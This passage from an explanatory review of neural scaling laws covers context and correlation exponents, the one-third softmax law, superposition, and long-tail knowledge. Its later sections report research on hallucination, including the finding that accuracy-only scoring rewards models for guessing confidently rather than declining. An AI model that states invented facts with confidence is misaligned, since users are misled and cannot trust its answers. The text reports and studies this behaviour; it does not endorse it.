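1. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^-γ, as in Hilberg's hypothesis.
2. The correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^-β.
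3. In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to P^(-1/2). A correlation is visible only if it is larger than the noise, so the longest usable context, n*, grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. A model that makes full use of this context has a reducible loss proportional to (n*)^-γ, which is P^(-γ/(2β)).

The artificial language with v = 32 and m = 8 fits this scheme. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds one level to the tree that connects them, which makes the correlation 8 times weaker and the reducible loss 4 times smaller. So β = 3 and γ = 2, and γ/(2β) is again 1/3.

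In an early test that used single characters as tokens, Cagnetta and Wyart found β ≈ 1.4 for Shakespeare's plays. If a model can use only t characters of context, more data should then stop helping at a training-set size proportional to t^2.8, so doubling the context should make that size about 7 times larger. Their transformers' learning curves levelled off in this way on both Shakespeare and Wikipedia articles. This confirmed step 3 but did not yet predict the learning curve's exponent.

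### The test on TinyStories and WikiText

The 2026 study used larger vocabularies and two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. TinyStories contains short stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText contains Wikipedia articles.

To find β, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token at a distance of n places, subtracted the number expected by chance, and measured the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Counting doesn't work for γ, because almost every long context occurs only once, so they trained language models and used the loss after n tokens of context to estimate the remaining uncertainty. For short contexts, this estimate stabilized as the training set grew and was nearly the same for different types of network.

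| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty against context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation against distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, from the eight smallest training sets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the loss at the predicted exponent | 42 times as much | 136 times as much |

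The measured exponents come from GPT-2-style transformers and agree well with the predictions. LLaMA-style transformers, tested only on TinyStories, also had a learning curve compatible with the prediction. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger training sets. When the fit includes 12 sizes, its range is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range.

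A second test compares the loss at different context lengths. If the theory is right, the loss after 5 tokens and the loss after 50 should follow the same curve once we rescale the loss by n^γ and the data by n^(2β). The curves for the GPT-2-style models did coincide. Those for the LLaMA-style model matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. With β = 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

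The WikiText figures are less certain than the TinyStories figures. Only three points determine γ, and correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. The study used the first power law because the usable context fell within its range.

The derivation concerns only the loss above the floor, but γ and the measured exponents both come from straight lines fitted to the whole loss on logarithmic axes. Both are therefore too small by roughly the same factor, so their agreement may be real even if the values are wrong. If the floor were 45% of the loss, a measured exponent of 0.185 would correspond to about 0.34 for the loss above the floor. This is close to the 1/3 that Liu and Gore consider universal, so these results don't rule out their view that the exponent is the same for all text.

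### Learning quickly within the context

A model's loss combines the uncertainty that remains because the usable context is short with the extra loss from using that context badly. Step 4 assumes that the model uses a stretch of context well almost as soon as its correlations become visible. If the extra loss falls as P^-δ, the exponent of the whole learning curve is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β).

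To check the assumption, Cagnetta and colleagues measured δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories. In every case δ exceeded 0.185, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and models that only count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. The exponent would be smaller for those learners.

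A better learner might also beat the formula, as the convolutional networks did on the artificial languages by exploiting hidden symbols before the correlations between distant tokens were visible. So γ/(2β) is a prediction for a class of learners that seems to include today's transformers, not a limit set by the text.

### Where the heavy tail went

Word frequencies do not appear in the formula, but γ and β are exponents of power laws in the data. The theory replaces the heavy tail of word frequencies with two others, in which distant tokens still matter a little. If only the previous 20 tokens helped predict the next one, the loss would stop following this power law once the model could use all 20.

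The two tails have opposite effects on learning speed. A smaller γ spreads the benefits of context over longer distances, which slows learning. A smaller β gives correlations a heavier tail, so they stay strong at long distances and the model needs less data to find them. If the β of TinyStories were 0.44 instead of 0.88 and γ stayed the same, the exponent would double to 0.37, and halving the loss would take 6.5 times the data instead of 42 times.

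Word frequencies could still matter indirectly. Dębowski's theorems imply that γ is at most a/(1+a). With a = 0.77 for rare English words, this limit is 0.435, and both measured values are below it. This is consistent with rare words keeping γ small but doesn't show that they do, because the artificial languages also have a finite γ without any rare rules. Cagnetta and colleagues consider Dębowski's model of text highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependencies.

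The theory also assumes that models are large enough for their data. When a model is too narrow for its vocabulary, as in the bigram model of Enoch and Dohmatob, word frequencies still determine how the loss falls with width. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that heavy-tailed frequencies may also explain how loss scales with training time.

### Limits of scale

The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, and the largest GPT-2-style model had 600 million parameters. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can take more than 100,000 tokens of context, and no one has tested the full formula at that scale.

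If a model trained on 100 million tokens of WikiText can use 30 tokens of context, then β = 0.94 implies that a model trained on 10 trillion tokens can use about 14,000. But the rate at which correlations in WikiText decline already changes at around 32 tokens, so β is unlikely to stay the same up to 14,000.

There is better evidence that γ remains meaningful. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested existing models of up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model C bytes of context from a long document, then 2C bytes, and measured how much the extra context improved predictions of the next 32 tokens. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the unknown floor. The benefit of doubling the context fell as a power of C across all the lengths they measured. They also cite another group's estimates, from passages of up to a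 few thousand characters, that correspond to γ between 0.24 and 0.43. The values for TinyStories and WikiText are within this range.

De Giuli compared a related theory with published data on how models' uncertainty falls as context grows, and found excellent fits for most models and collections of text. For the Qwen and Llama models, however, uncertainty at first fell faster than a power law, and it was still falling at the longest contexts, where the theory predicts that it levels off. For Wikipedia, the curve bends more sharply than the theory predicts.

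## Power-law learning curves from data without power laws

In the theories so far, the small exponents of learning curves come from a power law in the data's frequencies, variances, or correlations between distant tokens. One way to test this is to train networks on data without such power laws.

### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues used random walks on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Their graph was an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so a node had 13 neighbours on average. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. The list of visited nodes is like a text with a vocabulary of 8,192 words, and the model has to predict the next word.

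This text has no heavy tail, because most nodes have similar numbers of neighbours and so appear about equally often. The graph's spectrum doesn't follow a power law either, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially with distance.

Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still had power-law learning curves. The exponent was 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters, so halving the reducible loss took 2.5 times the data or about twice the parameters. Exponential curves with a floor fitted much worse, with a mean squared error 24 times as large for data and 7 times as large for parameters. On real web text the factor was about 15 for both, so the power law was roughly as clear for the walks as for text.

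The same experiment on other graphs, and on simplified versions of English, gave these average exponents:

| Training data | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.8 times as much |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.75 | 1.03 | 2.5 times |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 1.36 | 2.44 | 1.7 times |
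| Graph with hubs, 8,192 nodes | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.6 times |
| English reduced to pairs of tokens | 0.55 | 0.98 | 3.6 times |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 | 4.4 times |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 4.5 times |
| Real web text | 0.41 | 0.50 | 5.5 times |

In the graph with hubs, the number of links per node follows a power law. Adding this heavy tail changed the data exponent only from 0.75 to 0.74. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because the tail is short. Even the least connected nodes come up about once in 16,000 steps, so they all soon appear in the training data.

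### What counting alone explains

Learning a random walk means filling in a table of probabilities, and the obvious method is to count how often each node follows each other node. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated how fast the loss of such a counter falls:

1. A node with k neighbours has k - 1 probabilities to estimate. If the node has come up n times, chance variation in the counts adds about (k - 1)/(2n) to the loss at that node. (The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.)
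2. In a walk of D tokens, a node with share p comes up n = pD times. Its extra loss also has weight p in the average, so p cancels and leaves (k - 1)/(2D).
3. For the graph with 8,192 nodes, adding up all the nodes gives about 49,000/D.

The extra loss is therefore about 0.05 nats after a million tokens and 0.025 after two million. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, the variance-limited regime of the kernel theories. The frequencies cancel in step 2, so rare nodes don't slow the counter down once every transition has appeared many times. A heavy tail can slow counting only while many items are still new.

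So a power law in D is not surprising, since any learner that estimates a finite table by counting would show one. But counting doesn't explain why the transformers' exponent was 0.75 instead of 1, why the exponent on the largest graph was 1.36, or why the loss also follows a power law in the number of parameters. The exponent of 1.36 may come from an early stretch of the curve, before most transitions have appeared often. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their fitted exponents depended on the range of data included, and that the graph experiments needed careful tuning of the learning rate.

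The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. It is much weaker evidence about the small exponents of language models, because the exponents for graph data were all well above those for text.

### Simpler versions of English

The lower half of the table comes from a collection of educational web pages and three simplifications of it. In the simplest, each token depends only on the one before it. The other two consist of text generated by small transformers trained on the web pages. The estimated loss floor drops from 5.4 nats for the simplest version to 4.0 and 3.8 for the generated text and 3.2 for the real text, because the context in richer text gives more information about the next token.

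As the text gets richer, the exponent for parameters falls by half and the exponent for data falls from 0.55 to 0.41. The frequencies of single tokens should be similar in all four versions, so they can't account for much of this change. The likelier cause is the additional structure a model has to learn. However, Barkeshli and colleagues removed from the simplest version all token pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million of 130 million distinct pairs and cut off much of the tail.

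### A one-third law from softmax

If the data don't set the exponent, something in the network or its training must. One candidate is softmax, the formula that language models use to turn scores for tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 88%. A gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. A model must therefore put a large gap between the scores to give one token a probability near 100%.

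Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trained a one-layer "student" network to reproduce the probabilities given by a fixed "teacher" network of the same design. The inputs were random numbers with no power laws. When the teacher spread its probability over many options, the loss fell almost exponentially. When the teacher's distributions were peaked, with most of the probability on a few options, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3. The derivation has four steps:

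1. The student soon ranks the options much as the teacher does. After that, training mainly increases the overall size of its scores, s.
2. At size s, the student is unsure only about inputs where the two leading options almost tie. The margin that counts as a near-tie is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
3. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s².
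4. So s³ grows in proportion to the training time T, and the loss falls as T^(-1/3).

Doubling the scores halves the loss but makes its slope a quarter as steep, so the scores then grow a quarter as fast. The next doubling also requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 8 times as long.

Training time here means the number of steps weighted by the learning rate. Language models usually train on new text at every step, so training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the exponent for data is also 1/3.

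The power law holds only while the student's scores are large but still much smaller than the teacher's. Once the student is close to the teacher, the loss falls exponentially. So the theory implies that the power law will eventually give way to faster improvement, but it doesn't predict when this will happen for real models.

Real text seems peaked enough for the theory to apply. Chinchilla's estimated loss floor of 1.69 nats is equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In the Pythia models, the training-related part of the loss followed almost the same curve at every size, with exponents close to 1/3. The OLMo models gave similar results.

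Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, solved a related model that includes the noise from training on random examples. The model's error rate (the share of inputs for which its top choice is wrong) also falls with an exponent of 1/3. Gradually lowering the learning rate raises that exponent towards 1/2, so accuracy can improve faster even though the loss falls more slowly. They also reproduced the Pythia loss exponents, but found that moving either end of the fitted range by one checkpoint could change them considerably.

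### The same law inside attention

A transformer also uses softmax in its attention heads, which weight earlier tokens by relevance. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore extended the theory to attention heads in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026). They trained small networks with one softmax in the middle and another at the end. If either softmax had to produce peaked distributions, the loss fell no faster than T^(-1/3).

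They then looked for the bottleneck in real models. Late in the training of the largest Pythia model, the scores in the output layer stopped growing, while those in some attention heads kept growing roughly as T^(1/3). To test whether the final softmax was the only bottleneck, they removed it from the loss by training a student with 160 million parameters to match the raw scores of a finished model of the same size. If it had been, the loss should have fallen much faster, but the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3, and some attention scores kept growing.

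This moves the likely bottleneck from the output layer, where the first paper placed it, to attention. It is also better evidence than a fitted loss curve, because the theory predicts how the scores grow as well as how the loss falls. But the training experiment used only one small model.

### Width and depth

The one-third law describes how the loss falls during training. A separate explanation covers the loss that remains because the model is too small. It starts from the model's width, the number of coordinates in the vector that represents each token inside the network. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent at least 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, so the directions that represent them must overlap. This overlap, called superposition, also occurs in Enoch and Dohmatob's bigram model.

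Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network that compresses many features into a few coordinates and then reconstructs them. They could control how much the features overlapped:

- **Weak superposition.** The network stores only the most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is the combined share of the dropped features, so the exponent for width is the tail exponent a, much as in the quantization model.
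- **Strong superposition.** The network stores all the features in overlapping directions, and the loss comes from interference between them. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m. The loss therefore falls as 1/m.

With a = 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the width in the first case and twice the width in the second. Under strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law even when the feature frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank. The exponent stayed near 1 unless the tail was thin (a above 0.5), when it was larger.

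Four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, appear to have strong superposition. The overlaps between their token vectors fall roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The fitted exponent for width is 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1, though the error bar excludes 1. The theory explains the two extremes better than the transition between them, for which Liu and colleagues have only a rule that fits their experiments.

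The third mechanism is *inverse depth scaling*, in which doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), most layers make similar small corrections to the same internal vector, and their errors partly cancel. Averaging independent errors over twice as many layers halves the mean squared error, which is roughly proportional to this part of the loss. The paper rejects the idea that each added layer handles a new level of abstraction, as in the networks that learned the artificial hierarchical languages. It allows that groups of layers may have different roles, and that other mechanisms could produce the same law.

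Why the layers should be so similar is less clear. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) examines this question and notes that in an earlier theory of a simplified linear form of attention, the power law in depth comes from a power-law spectrum in the data. So the argument for excluding the data as the cause is weaker for depth than for training time.

### What it costs to halve the loss

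Liu and Gore combine the three mechanisms in one formula:

loss = floor + c₁/T^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth

They call their hypothesis neural scaling universality. The exponents should be the same for a wide range of data and architectures, while the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ vary. The cost of halving the reducible loss follows in three steps:

1. The training term halves when T doubles three times, which takes 8 times the data.
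2. The other two terms halve when width and depth both double. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width² × depth, so this takes 8 times the parameters.
3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving everything takes 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute.

The reducible loss falls as compute to the power -1/6. Doubling compute removes 11% of it, and multiplying compute by a million removes 90%.

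Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of models. For Pythia, they let the exponent for training time vary and got values between 0.31 and 0.37, but the models cover too narrow a range of widths and depths to test the other two terms well. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range, and their results were consistent with all three laws after Liu and Gore excluded runs with too little training. The Farseer models, a more recent family, followed one-third laws in both data and parameters. But their width and depth always grow in proportion, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

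In most of these fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so the fits show that the formula is compatible with the data but not that the data require it. More informative evidence comes from Barkeshli and colleagues, who independently refitted the Chinchilla results without assuming the exponents. They got an exponent of 0.16 to 0.18 for compute, close to 1/6. The exponent for data was less stable, averaging 0.41 and mostly ranging from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size.

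If the hypothesis is right, the steeply diminishing returns in loss come from how the networks learn, so engineers might be able to change the exponent without changing the data. One proposal is to choose a group of tokens first and then a token within it, so that no single softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Others are to build in restrictions on which positions attention can use, or to find training algorithms that beat ordinary gradient descent. Nobody has yet shown that any of these raises the exponent in a large language model. Liu and Gore cite Muon as an example of a newer algorithm that speeds up training by a constant factor but leaves the exponent about the same.

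Improving only the coefficient can still be valuable. Lowering the coefficient for data by 10% cuts the data needed to reach a given loss by 27%, because the amount needed is proportional to the cube of the coefficient.

### Can a heavy tail hide behind the one-third law?

Kühn and colleagues also considered a model with many separate tasks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Each task has its own parameters, and the error on each eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3. In the report's notation, the exponent of the total error is the smaller of 1/3 and a/(1+a). The 1/3 limit comes from improving on tasks the model has already trained on, and the a/(1+a) limit from training on new ones.

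The two limits are equal at a = 0.5. If the tail is thinner (a above 0.5), training dynamics are the tighter limit, and halving the error takes 8 times the data. The data distribution is the tighter limit if the tail is heavier. One estimate of a for rare English words is above 0.5 and the other is below it. At a = 0.77, the tail alone would allow an exponent of 0.44, so the one-third law would apply. At a = 0.37, the tail would limit the exponent to 0.27. So if words were separate tasks, measurements of word frequencies would be too uncertain to show which limit applies.

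Error from a heavy tail can also be included in the fitted floor. Suppose a model has room for only the 10,000 most common tasks. Its error on all the others stays constant and so becomes part of the floor, while the rest of its error falls with an exponent of 1/3. The good fits to Pythia are therefore compatible with a heavy tail that limits what each model can learn. Such a tail would affect how the floor falls as models grow, so the evidence on width matters as much as the one-third law.

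### Fixed exponents or exponents set by the data

The universality hypothesis conflicts with the γ/(2β) theory, which predicted exponents of 0.19 for TinyStories and 0.14 for WikiText from the statistics of each text. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the data early on, when a model's predictions are spread out and softmax has little effect. The one-third law would apply later, once the predictions become peaked. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that the data-derived exponents do not account for the loss floor.

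Neither reply accounts for Barkeshli and colleagues' results, which do include a floor. Their average exponents for data ranged from 0.36, for a four-layer transformer on real text, to 1.36 on the largest graph. The graphs may fall outside the theory, because the right prediction on a graph is an even split between many neighbours rather than a peak. Real text should fall within the theory, but its exponent still varied from 0.36 to 0.55, depending on the number of layers and the training setup.

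The fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer can't show whether exponents depend on the data, because all three model families were trained on large, mixed collections of text. Collections this similar might give similar exponents even if the data does affect them.

A better experiment would use artificial text with peaked next-token distributions, a floor that we can calculate exactly, and a tail exponent that we can adjust. The list of items would have to be long enough that new ones kept appearing throughout training, and the models large enough that width and depth did not matter. The theories then make clearly different predictions about how much data it takes to halve the reducible loss:

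| Tail exponent a | Fixed one-third law | Counting theory | Both limits, as in Kühn and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 times | 64 times | 64 times |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Liu, Liu and colleagues added power-law structure to the data for their one-layer network, and the exponent stayed at 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues proposed varying the tail continuously in their transformer experiments but left that for later. A second set of runs should keep the text the same and replace softmax in both attention and the output layer. If the exponent changed, the architecture would be the cause.

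Repeating the training text provides another test. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of data, so once a collection is large and diverse enough, further passes over it should keep lowering the loss. In a counting theory, a model can't learn facts missing from the collection by training on it again. When Xu and colleagues trained models on repeated text, a shortage of distinct tokens hurt larger models more, which favours the counting theory on this point. But they used at most 400 million distinct tokens, which may be too few to meet Liu and Gore's condition that the collection be large and diverse enough.

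## Rare facts, concepts and events in trained systems

Because loss is an average, it can fall while a model still gets most rare facts wrong. Researchers have therefore tested models on individual facts and concepts and compared the results with how often each appears in the training data. Frequency should matter most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because the counting theories are most likely to hold for them.

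### Questions about rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many training documents were relevant to each question in two trivia collections. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. In a sample they checked by hand, a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

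The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by an average of roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

People who could read the background text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, because the first model had done badly on them too. This is good evidence that frequency in the training data affects accuracy and is not just correlated with it.

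Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10^18 parameters, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM. Their introduction gives 10^15, which shows how loose such estimates are. They also expected adding more sources to help little, because the same facts tended to be common or rare across five separately collected training sets.

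Later models have improved a great deal without approaching that size. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly. The test has 4,326 factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. It does not record how many documents support each answer, so the result can't be compared directly with the forecast. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

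Kandpal and colleagues also tried giving models the information they lacked. When given the right Wikipedia paragraph, models did best on questions about the rarest facts, just as people had. When an ordinary keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, accuracy was no longer low for rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraphs for them. A model with a search tool can use a fact that is written down somewhere it can find, even if the fact isn't repeated thousands of times in its training data, so the heavy tail limits what the model remembers much more than what it can answer.

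### Recall of scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from the broadest, such as health, with more than 8 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

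A service called SourceVerify checked whether each reference was real and accurate, and a language model judged its relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave each reference a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the others tested it against human reviewers. SourceVerify agreed with the reviewers 94% of the time and never passed an invented reference as real.

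For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows what the formula predicts. The last column is far beyond the models used for the fit.

| Topic | Works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | 10 trillion |
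|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| School dropout | 19,000 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Making a topic ten times rarer lowers quality about as much as halving the size of the model. When quality is near its maximum, halving the remaining gap takes about 3 times as many parameters or 32 times as many works on the topic. Returns to a topic's frequency therefore diminish steeply, but a larger model makes up for a topic being much rarer.

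DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. But across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores were almost uncorrelated with topic frequency, because it did well on nearly all of them.

Larger models also recalled less widely cited papers. Correct references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter model were the same book with different years.

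Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to superposition. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference between overlapping facts, so rare facts are the first to disappear when a model shrinks. They present this explanation as motivation for the formula, not as a proof.

They also ranked 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex by frequency and found a Zipf exponent of 1.23, so a = 0.23. This nearly matches the 0.24 that Michaud and colleagues got from clusters of tokens, though the match means less because that figure is very uncertain. The exponent also varies along the curve, from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics, so a single exponent for all of scholarship doesn't show how much thinner the tail gets. In a counting theory, halving the unseen share takes 41 times as much data at a = 0.23, but only about 3 times as much at a = 2 (a Zipf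 exponent of 3).

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, of which size accounts for 42 percentage points and frequency for 18. Training must explain much of the rest, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05, though both have 8 billion parameters. The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because it affects how many right answers there are. To name ten papers on a topic with 32, a model must know almost a third of them.

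### Stored but not recalled

A model may fail to give a fact that it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated these recall failures from cases where the model hadn't stored the fact. Frontier models had stored nearly all of the facts, so most of their errors were recall failures. Letting models reason before they answered recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't give directly, and the gains were especially large for rare facts.

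Reasoning helped less in the tests by Smith and colleagues. It raised the score of the smallest Qwen3 model but lowered the scores of the two larger ones (14 and 32 billion parameters). This may be because reasoning can't recover what a model never stored.

Frontier models should have plenty of room for facts. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A date within a given century takes about 15 bits, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could store about 200 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else.

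### Rare concepts in images

Udandarao and colleagues found that image models needed exponentially more examples of a concept for linear gains in performance. Two further experiments make it less likely that something other than frequency explains this trend. One used a model trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Its accuracy fell, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in the other experiment, which used models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

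They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 very rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 models they tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on ImageNet, a standard test. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as accuracy rose.

The later work on references suggests a milder reading of "exponentially more". In the middle of an S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in frequency adds about the same number of points, while near the top the remaining error falls as a power law. The image models may have been in the middle of such a curve, although nobody has shown this. The image generators in the study had at most 4.3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

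Udandarao and colleagues recommend rebalancing the training data, since different web collections tend to lack the same concepts. This can require far fewer new images than collecting more of everything. Suppose a collection of 400 million images has 100 images of each of the 290 rare concepts, and we want 10,000 of each. Crawling the web at random would require a collection 100 times as large, but searching for the rare concepts would add only about 2.9 million images, less than 1% of the original collection.

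Developers can also get more out of the data they have. Xu and colleagues trained models on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

### Facts seen once

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the probability that a learner's next observation will be of something it has not seen before. If 200 of 1,000 statements about people's birthdays concern people who appear only once, the next statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new.

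To see why, we can remove each of the 1,000 statements in turn and check whether its person appears in the other 999. The person is missing in exactly 200 cases. The chance that the person is missing is also the memorising learner's error in the counting theories, so we can estimate that error without knowing the tail exponent.

The estimate assumes that observations are independent. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a 1996 thesis, tested the estimate on a million words of text and found it inexact, probably because words come in clumps.

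Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to prove a lower limit on how often some models state falsehoods. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In the birthday example, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. About 20% of new statements would concern people missing from the training data.
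2. A calibrated model that writes freely must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
3. It can't tell which of these are true. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so nearly all of its new statements are false.

The rate of false statements is therefore at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. This bound holds for any architecture, even if the training data contain no errors, but it applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, where it can learn the rule, or on facts it has seen several times.

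The *Nature* paper extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. It also points out that the theorem doesn't explain invented references. Most publications are mentioned many times, so few should appear only once in the training data. The more likely cause is that the network represents publications poorly, which fits the strong effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found.

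Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by training simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films and varying how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. More unequal frequencies led to fewer false statements, because common facts filled more of the sample and fewer facts appeared only once. However, the sample also covered fewer different facts.

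Repeating some of the training data also reduced false statements. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, a small language model, false statements in its output fell by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition reduced them by 8–10%, and only when it came early in training. Late repetition made T5-Small write more often about facts it had learned well, but its accuracy on direct questions barely changed.

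### Declining to answer

A model that says "I don't know" can avoid false statements about facts it never learned. The *Nature* paper tried a simple version of this on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
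|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. But most benchmarks count only right answers, so every model would score lower with the check than without it. The paper proposes telling models the penalty for a wrong answer and scoring them accordingly.

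Models vary widely in how well they decline to answer questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had equal knowledge, but Llama declined more often and gave false answers to 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5 Mini declined about half of all questions, and declining that often makes a model much less useful.

*PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that don't exist. On average, the models invented an answer 33% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16% when asked whether it existed. Declining to answer makes a model's ignorance less harmful without adding to its knowledge, and the models that declined most often also tended to decline questions about real concepts.

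### Driverless cars

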